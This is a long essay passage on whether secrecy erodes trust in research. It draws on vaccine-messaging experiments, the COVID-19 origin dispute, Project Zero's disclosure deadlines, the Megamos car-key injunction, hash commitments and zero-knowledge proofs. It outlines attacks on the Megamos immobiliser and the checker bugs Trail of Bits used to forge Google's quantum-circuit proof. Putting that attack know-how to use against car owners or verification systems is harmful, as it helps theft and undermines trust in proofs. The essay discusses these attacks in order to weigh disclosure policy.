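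In Aarhus University's *Why we need to talk openly about vaccine side effects*, Michael Bang Petersen argues that officials can address hesitation that is based on known facts, while vagueness makes people suspect that someone is misleading them. He expects openness to preserve trust into the next health crisis. That is plausible, but an experiment on how people react to a message cannot show how they will feel years later.

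Other studies found smaller benefits. According to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, researchers randomly assigned British adults in April 2021 to read either a persuasive message about COVID-19 vaccines or a balanced one. Overall, readers trusted the balanced message no less than the persuasive one, and those with neutral or negative views of the vaccine trusted the balanced message slightly more. The researchers found similar results for messages about nuclear power. Balanced messages also provoked less reactance in readers with neutral or negative views, according to The Communication Initiative.

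*The impact of nontransparent health communication during the COVID-19 pandemic* reports a survey of 763 people who were hesitant about the vaccines. Almost 35% said that communication from scientists and politicians had made them more sceptical of vaccines in general, and about 61% of this group felt that key information was missing. But people don't always know why they distrust something. The same respondents found a message that gave only the vaccine's relative benefit as trustworthy as one that gave its absolute benefits and harms.

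Only a few experiments have tested trust in researchers. Altenmüller, Nuding and Gollwitzer (2021), in *No harm in being self-corrective*, had people in Germany read invented interviews with psychologists. In their second study, with 365 participants, one psychologist said he had doubts about his earlier findings, said he had none, or did not mention the matter, depending on the version. Another said whether he would adopt reforms meant to make research more reliable. Participants then rated both psychologists on scales from 1 to 6.

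| What the researcher said | Integrity and benevolence | Credibility of future findings |
|---|---|---|
| He had no doubts about his findings | 4.23 | 3.63 |
| Nothing about doubts | 4.79 | 4.24 |
| He had some doubts | 5.00 | 4.28 |
| He would not adopt the reforms | 4.03 | 3.46 |
| He was undecided about the reforms | 4.38 | 3.76 |
| He would adopt the reforms | 4.98 | 4.31 |

Denying any doubt lowered the first psychologist's scores by about 0.6 points on both measures. Expressing doubt did not hurt his credibility, but it did not improve it significantly compared with saying nothing about doubt. A researcher who does not mention a weakness may therefore lose no credibility until someone finds it.

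The results on reforms are more relevant to secrecy. In the first study, with 337 participants, the reforms included sharing data openly and registering plans in advance. Participants rated the psychologist's credibility at about 2.9 when he refused the reforms and about 4.2 when he accepted some or many of them. But he gave no safety reason for refusing and said only that his field did not need the reforms, so participants may have marked him down for complacency rather than secrecy.

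The samples were also unusual. The researchers excluded 184 of the 521 people who completed the first study, mostly because they had misread what the psychologist said. Nearly two-thirds of participants in the second study were students. But of these experiments, this is still the closest to the situation in a research community, because participants judged a scientist's attitude to error.

Scientists seem to expect a worse reaction than these participants gave. The Association for Psychological Science reports on a survey of researchers who had lost confidence in one of their own findings but had not said so. Some worried about how others would see the admission or about hurting their co-authors. Others did not know how to disclose their doubts or thought the finding too obscure to matter. Their fear may be more reasonable than the German results suggest, because colleagues who decide on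 jobs and grants may judge an admitted error more harshly than the public does.

Expressing doubt that the evidence does not justify can also damage trust. In 2025 the CDC changed its website to cast doubt on the established finding that vaccines do not cause autism. Robert Böhm and colleagues tested how Americans reacted to the change in an experiment described in the University of Copenhagen's *Uncertainty-based communication fuels vaccine scepticism* (2026). The new wording reduced trust in health authorities, according to the life-science network LISAvienna, and CIDRAP's *Words matter* reports that the effect was similar across political parties. Böhm recommended that officials who express uncertainty also explain the overall state of the research.

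### The dispute over COVID-19's origin

In these experiments, people reacted to a single message or announcement. The dispute over the origin of COVID-19 shows how people reacted over several years, though without a control group.

On 19 February 2020, 27 prominent scientists rejected a laboratory origin for COVID-19. Their statement in The Lancet said they "strongly condemn conspiracy theories suggesting that COVID-19 does not have a natural origin". Peter Daszak, who organised it, led EcoHealth Alliance, which had funded coronavirus research at the Wuhan Institute of Virology. The signatories declared no competing interests, and The Lancet did not publish Daszak's fuller disclosure until June 2021.

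In March 2020 Kristian Andersen and four other scientists argued in Nature Medicine that SARS-CoV-2 was not purposely created, and wrote that they did not believe "any type of laboratory-based scenario is plausible". In 2023 a committee of the US House of Representatives released private messages from early February 2020 in which Andersen had called a laboratory escape likely. Andersen said that the group had changed its mind as new evidence came in, and that science should work this way. Critics answered that some of the messages showed doubts the paper had left out. Altenmüller's results suggest that scientists can lose credibility by sounding certain, but nobody has tested what happens when their private doubts become public three years later.

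These statements discouraged discussion without forbidding it. Facebook went further on 8 February 2021, when it added the claim that the virus was "man-made or manufactured" to the list of false claims it would remove. Facebook wanted to limit misinformation during a pandemic, and people who condemned such claims often feared that the claims would encourage prejudice against Asians. Because Facebook considered the claim false, its rule was not mainly a response to an information hazard, unlike the bird flu redactions.

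The wording of Facebook's rule covered claims that the virus was engineered, but not claims that a natural virus had escaped from a laboratory by accident. People often called both ideas "the lab leak theory", so it was easy to think Facebook had banned the whole subject.

On 14 May 2021, 18 scientists wrote in Science that a natural origin and a laboratory accident both remained viable, and asked for a proper investigation. On 26 May President Biden said he had told the intelligence agencies to report on the question within 90 days. Facebook dropped its rule the same day, 107 days after introducing it. In an internal email from that July, later released by a House committee, a Facebook executive wrote that the company had been under pressure from the administration and others, and should not have removed the claim.

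The removals did not keep the idea from spreading. In March 2020, 29% of Americans told the Pew Research Center that the virus had come from a laboratory. In a Politico and Harvard poll in mid-2021, 52% said it had leaked from one. The pollsters asked different questions, and much else happened between the polls, including the scientists' letter and Biden's order, so these figures can't show whether the removals slowed or hastened the change.

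Polls on trust are even harder to interpret. Pew found that 87% of Americans had at least a fair amount of confidence in scientists in April 2020, but only 73% did in October 2023. Confidence fell much further among Republicans than among Democrats. Americans also argued bitterly in those years about masks, closed schools and vaccine mandates. The dispute over COVID's origin probably contributed to the decline, but no poll can separate its effect from the rest.

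Facebook's reversal did not mean that the virus was man-made, and its origin is still disputed. The main obstacle to an answer has been missing evidence. In June 2025 a WHO advisory group said it could not rule out any of the main explanations, partly because China had not provided information the group had requested, such as early genetic sequences and details of laboratory safety in Wuhan. Facebook's rule affected what people could post for three and a half months, but the missing records have kept scientists from properly testing the explanations for years.

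### When withholding helps or hurts

A group seems least likely to lose credibility by withholding information when its audience already respects its expertise and has little sympathy for the withheld information. Biologists who trust a journal's editors might accept the removal of a pathogen's gene sequence, but rivals who need the sequence or doubt the claim have more reason to object, as the botulism researchers did.

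Withholding information is more likely to reduce trust when a group publishes a redacted document to prove that it has done nothing wrong, or when it sounds certain in public but has private doubts that may later come out. Secrecy that nobody notices may not reduce trust at first, but a group that relies on this is assuming that nobody will ever notice.

It is unclear how much an honest explanation for withholding information helps. The results on redaction and censorship are discouraging, but neither experiment tested a believable warning that publication could cause many deaths. Scientists might respond differently from the public, because they can judge whether the danger is realistic and often know the people giving the warning. They may also be more suspicious, since they know how much leaving out a method can hide.

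Researchers could test this by sending each specialist one of three versions of a manuscript: complete, without the methods, or without the methods but with a note from independent reviewers who had read them. The specialists would say how much they believed the main claim and trusted its authors. The researchers could then reveal an error in the methods and ask again. The new answers would show whether people forgive a hidden mistake as readily as a published one, and whether they also lose trust in the reviewers who vouched for the methods.

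## Can a result be checked while its details stay secret?

When independent reviewers vouch for a hidden method, outsiders still have to trust the reviewers. Computer security researchers have developed methods that require less trust. They can commit to publishing on a set date, publish a digital fingerprint of a document they will release later, or prove mathematically that they have a solution without revealing it.

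### Ninety days to fix a flaw

Researchers who find a flaw in software usually tell its maker first, so that the maker can fix it before criminals learn of it. Without a deadline, the maker might put off the repair indefinitely. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, therefore gives makers 90 days to release a fix. If they do, the team normally waits another 30 days for users to install it and then publishes the details. If they don't, it publishes on day 90. Project Zero's *90+30 policy* allows 14 extra days for a maker that has almost finished, and cuts the 90 days to seven if attackers are already using the flaw.

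Google Project Zero chose a fixed disclosure period partly because it can't tell whether an attacker has already found the same flaw, in which case secrecy protects the attacker as well as the users. The team wrote that attackers have already found the same flaw often enough to affect its policy (Google Project Zero, 2019).

In July 2025 the team also began to announce each report within about a week of making it. According to Willis (2025), the announcement gives the maker, the product, the report date and the deadline, but does not describe the flaw. Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* (2025), a running list, includes a flaw in Apple's macOS that the team reported on 30 October 2026, with a deadline of 28 January 2027. The official encryption warnings of December 2026 did not name the weak algorithm or give a date for publishing the attack.

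In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (2010), Arora, Krishnan, Telang and Yang compared how quickly software makers fixed public flaws and flaws that only the maker knew about. They estimated that disclosure made a fix nearly two and a half times as likely at any given moment. For example, if makers had a 1% chance of fixing a private flaw each day, it would take about 69 days to fix half of such flaws. With a 2.5% chance, it would take about 27 days.

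These data are more than twenty years old. They also concern flaws that were already public. A deadline works mainly as a threat, so its effect could be larger or smaller. Attackers also learn from publicity, so faster repair does not always mean less harm.

The researchers shared their data, which let others question the result. A blogger at The Shape of Code (2016) plotted how long flaws from 2001 to 2003 had stayed open, and the plot seemed to contradict the belief that publicity speeds up repairs. But a simple plot can mislead if researchers tend to keep the most serious flaws private and makers hurry to fix those. Repairs will then look faster after private reporting, even if publicity would speed up every repair.

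Keeping details secret until a deadline interferes little with error correction. The maker can test the claim immediately and has a strong incentive to find mistakes, and everyone else can test it once the deadline passes. But the method suits flaws that somebody can repair before the deadline. Publishing the gene sequence of a deadly toxin after 90 days would be much riskier, because doctors might still have no treatment.

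### A paper on car keys and a delay without an end

In 2013 an English court indefinitely delayed the publication of a paper on immobilisers, which stop a car's engine from starting unless a chip in the key identifies itself correctly. Roel Verdult, Flavio Garcia and Barış Ege had found serious weaknesses in Megamos Crypto, a secret cipher in the keys of many Volkswagen, Audi, Fiat, Honda and Volvo models.

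The researchers told the Swiss company that made the chip in November 2012 and planned to publish in August 2013. That gave the company nine months, three more than is usual for hardware, according to Communications of the ACM (2013). But Volkswagen learned of the paper only on 23 May 2013. By then Garcia had moved from the Netherlands to the University of Birmingham, so Volkswagen could go to the High Court in London.

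On 25 June the judge barred publication, weighing academic freedom against "the security of millions of Volkswagen cars". The companies that supplied the chip and the immobiliser had asked the researchers to remove one definition from the paper, but the researchers had refused. A reader's comment on Princeton CITP's *British Court Blocks Publication of Car Security Paper* quotes the judge as calling this "not the action of responsible academics". The judge also pointed out that a redacted paper could still say that the cipher was weak and that an attack existed.

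Garcia's move may have decided the outcome. In 2008 a Dutch judge had let researchers from Verdult's university publish flaws in a smart card used on public transport, although the card's maker had sued to stop them.

The order was temporary but had no end date. *Volkswagen stops academics from revealing car hack* (Satter, 2013) reported that the University of Birmingham did not say how long it would hold the paper. The researchers negotiated an agreement with Volkswagen, and the paper appeared in August 2015 with one sentence removed, which described part of the chip's calculations, according to *Volkswagen Sued Researchers To Hide Key Hacking Flaw* (The Truth About Cars, 2015). That sentence may have been the definition that the suppliers had wanted removed in June 2013, in which case the compromise took two years to reach even though it had been available from the start.

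The delay probably gave car owners only limited protection. Verdult and Garcia (2015), in *Cryptanalysis of the Megamos Crypto Automotive Immobilizer*, describe three attacks, all of which require access to both the car and its key:

- Breaking the cipher itself takes about 2^56 encryptions, or two days on a specialised computer. Only a new cipher would prevent this.
- On chips whose memory is unlocked, a thief can overwrite the secret key piece by piece and work it out within 30 minutes.
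- Some carmakers filled the first third of the key with zeros, which lets a thief with a large precomputed table find the rest in minutes.

Verdult and Garcia understood that measures had since been taken against the two quicker attacks, which may have made the delay worthwhile for new cars. But owners of existing cars could have protected themselves against the 30-minute attack by using a suitable reader to lock the chip's memory, and the injunction kept the researchers from explaining how.

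Thieves may not have needed the paper. The researchers had extracted the cipher from a program for locksmiths, which had been online since 2009, according to Bitdefender. Police had told the researchers about unexplained car thefts, and suspected that the thieves were using electronic devices to get around immobilisers. Nobody knows how many thefts the delay prevented, if any.

The injunction also meant that other designers had to wait to learn from the paper. The computer scientist Ed Felten wrote on Princeton's blog that the paper was valuable mainly because it explained how capable engineers came to sell a vulnerable product. Part of the reason was that they had kept the cipher secret. The Next Web (2015) argued that someone in the industry could have pointed out the flaws if the designs had been public. Verdult and Garcia recommended switching to a cipher that cryptographers had openly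 reviewed, and estimated that a better chip would cost at most a dollar more.

### Hashes and the date of a claim

While the injunction was in force, Verdult, Garcia and Ege (2013) put their paper on record without revealing it. Their one-page notice, *Dismantling Megamos Crypto*, included a 128-character string beginning 9d05ba88. This was a cryptographic hash of the paper, a fingerprint that a computer calculates from the whole text.

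Anyone can calculate the hash of a document, but nobody knows a practical way to recover the document from a good hash, or to find two documents with the same hash. Changing one letter changes the hash completely. With SHA-256, a common hash function, the hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba and the hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db3.

A researcher can use this to commit to a claim. Suppose the team that discovered the botulinum toxin had wanted to keep its conclusion private in October 2013. It could have proceeded as follows:

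1. The team writes "No existing antitoxin neutralises this toxin", adds a long random number, and calculates the hash of the two together.
2. It publishes only the hash, in a newspaper or another place that records the date.
3. A year later it publishes the sentence and the random number. Anyone can recalculate the hash and see that it matches.

The random number prevents guessing. Without it, a reader could calculate the hashes of a few likely sentences and see which one matched.

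The match would prove that the team had written exactly this sentence by October 2013. But the sentence was false, because an existing antitoxin did work, and the hash would still have matched. An older form of commitment had the same problem. In 1610 Galileo circulated a jumble of letters that he later rearranged into a Latin sentence saying that he had seen Saturn as three bodies. The letters secured his claim to the discovery, but he had actually seen Saturn's rings.

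A dated hash can still help with error correction, because the group that published it can't quietly change its claim after learning that it was wrong. But the group can cheat by publishing hashes of several contradictory predictions and later revealing only the one that came true. To prevent this, it has to list all its hashes in one place and explain any that it never reveals.

In the Megamos case, removing one sentence from the paper changed its hash, so the version published in 2015 cannot match the hash in the notice from 2013. Only someone with the original can check the researchers' claim. If they had published a separate hash for each section, readers could still have checked the unchanged sections.

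AI companies now use hashes for software flaws. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it published hashes of the details of many flaws that the software's maintainers had not yet fixed, and promised to reveal the details after each fix. Outsiders will then be able to check the details against the hash and confirm that Anthropic knew about the flaw in April. Until then, they can't tell whether a hash stands for a serious flaw or a mistaken report.

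Anthropic and OpenAI's December 2026 joint statement on encryption contains no hash. Each company could have published a hash of its full report plus a random number without revealing anything about the attack. Once the reports became public, people could have checked how much each company knew by 5 December and whether both had found the same weakness.

### Proving that a secret solution works

A zero-knowledge proof does more than a hash, because it convinces a checker that a claim is true while revealing nothing else. Suppose Ana has a red ball and a green ball that are otherwise identical, and wants to convince a colour-blind friend that their colours differ. The friend holds the balls behind his back, decides whether to swap them, and shows them again. Ana then says whether he swapped them.

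If the balls were the same colour, Ana could only guess, and she would be right half the time. The chance of guessing correctly 20 times in a row is 1 in 1,048,576. After 20 correct answers, the friend can be almost certain that the balls differ, but he still doesn't know which one is red.

Computers can produce similar proofs about programs. The security company Trail of Bits gives a simple example in *We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026). A user runs a program that adds two secret numbers and obtains a proof that it ran correctly and produced 5. Anyone can check the proof without learning whether the numbers were 2 and 3 or 1 and 4. The same technique works with a program that tests a secret design if enough computing power is available, since producing the proof takes far more computation than running the program.

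### Google's hidden circuits

In March 2026 Google's quantum computing group used such a proof for a security result. The group had designed more efficient circuits, or sequences of operations, for breaking 256-bit elliptic-curve cryptography. It estimated that a quantum computer with fewer than half a million physical qubits, its basic units, could find a key in as little as nine minutes, though no such machine existed yet.

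Google did not publish the circuits, because someone with a large enough quantum computer could use them. But it also worried about asking people to believe an estimate they could not check. Google Research's *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* argues that unsupported estimates can themselves harm a cryptocurrency by frightening its users. The proof was meant to support the estimate while keeping the circuits secret. Symbolic Software (2026), a cryptography company, thought this approach reasonable in principle for a disclosure problem with "no good precedent".

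Google wrote a program that simulated a secret circuit on 9,024 random inputs, checked the answers and counted the resources used. The proof showed that Google had a circuit that passed. One version needed at most 1,175 qubits of working memory and 2.7 million Toffoli gates, a costly type of quantum operation. (Each of these qubits is a reliable unit that a real machine would build from many physical ones.)

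Random testing can miss rare failures. A circuit that failed on one input in a thousand would have only about a 1 in 8,000 chance of passing all 9,024 tests, but one that failed on one input in 100,000 would pass about 91% of the time. The attack can tolerate failures that rare. A more important limitation is that the proof covered only one step, adding two points on the curve, which the full attack repeats many times. The nine-minute figure also depended on assumptions about the speed and error rate of future machines, which readers had to judge as they would in any other paper.

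Ivezic (2026) wrote on a NIST mailing list, in *Improved quantum attack on ECDSA from Google?*, that the proof was arguably stronger than conventional peer review for this type of claim. That would be true if the checking program had no mistakes.

About two weeks after Google's announcement, Trail of Bits published a forged proof that passed Google's checker. It appeared to describe a better circuit than either of Google's, with 1,164 qubits and no Toffoli gates. The circuit actually used almost six million Toffoli gates and could not have run on a quantum computer.

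Trail of Bits had exploited two mistakes in Google's program. The program did not check whether each operation in the secret circuit was a valid type, so an invalid code could make it perform a Toffoli gate without counting it. It also allowed an operation to use the same qubit as both input and output, which made it possible to erase a qubit's value. Quantum gates cannot do this because they have to be reversible. A count of zero Toffoli gates would have made any expert suspicious, but Trail of Bits could have chosen a believable number instead.

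Google corrected the program, and the forgery did not affect Google's scientific claims. Trail of Bits found the mistakes only because Google had published the program and clear instructions for using it. The circuits stayed secret, but errors in the program for checking them could still be found and were corrected quickly. Trail of Bits concluded that zero-knowledge proofs "redistribute" trust from scientific experts to programming languages, compilers and cryptographers, rather than removing the need for it.

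By 2 June, other people had publicly reproduced and improved Google's secret circuits, according to *Google's Secret Quantum Circuits for Breaking ECC Reproduced and Improved* (2026). In *Why mathematicians are suddenly hiding research results*, Bischoff wrote for Scientific American that Google's secrecy had "backfired". The proof may have helped competitors, because experts learned from it that a better circuit existed and exactly how good it was. From the qubit counts alone, Trail of Bits could identify one problem that Google had probably solved, since a well-known method would have needed about 512 extra qubits.

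The public work also supported Google's claim better than the proof had, because others could examine how such a circuit worked. About two months of secrecy helped defenders little, since no quantum computer was close to running the attack.

A simpler test might have worked for the weaknesses announced in December 2026, if the attack didn't need too much computing power. Outside cryptographers could have created a new key pair, given the companies only the public key and asked them to find the private key. Finding it would have shown that the attack worked without revealing how. But the test would also have revealed which algorithm the companies could attack, so they might have agreed to it only in private.

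### Mistakes outside the stated claim

Google could prove that its circuits passed the test because a computer can run the test. Most dangerous research can't be checked this way, because no program can establish that a laboratory gave mice the right dose or that an antitoxin was at full strength. A biologist could prove that a statistical result followed from secret data, but the proof would be just as valid if the data came from a faulty experiment.

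Walther Bothe's graphite measurement had this kind of mistake. A proof that he had calculated correctly from his readings would not have revealed that boron could escape from his sample as it burned.

The same limit applies to a newer use of these proofs in AI. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes a system that lets a company commit to a particular model and then prove that a given reply came from it. Outside testers could use this to check that the company had not substituted another model. They would still have to decide which questions to ask, and the proof would not show that a reply is true or that the model is safe.

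A reviewer with access to the details can ask questions that nobody anticipated, such as whether a staff survey counted missing answers as negative ones. Wider publication brings in people the original group would not have thought to invite, as when Trail of Bits treated a question about quantum computing as a search for software bugs. For this reason, Trail of Bits argued that a proof cannot replace eventual disclosure. A group can combine the methods by publishing a hash or a proof immediately and setting a date to release the rest.

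| Method | What outsiders can check before the details appear | Step of error correction it keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed deadline | Usually nothing, though the maker can test the claim | Testing by the maker at once; testing and criticism by everyone after the deadline |
| Delay with no end date, as in the Megamos case | Nothing beyond what the researchers may say | Testing by companies that already have the details; the rest waits for a court or an agreement |
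| Hash commitment | That a fixed document exists, but not what it says | Holding the group to its original claim once it publishes the document |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Whether one precisely stated claim is true, if the checking program is sound | Testing of that claim, but not criticism of the hidden method or of assumptions outside the claim |
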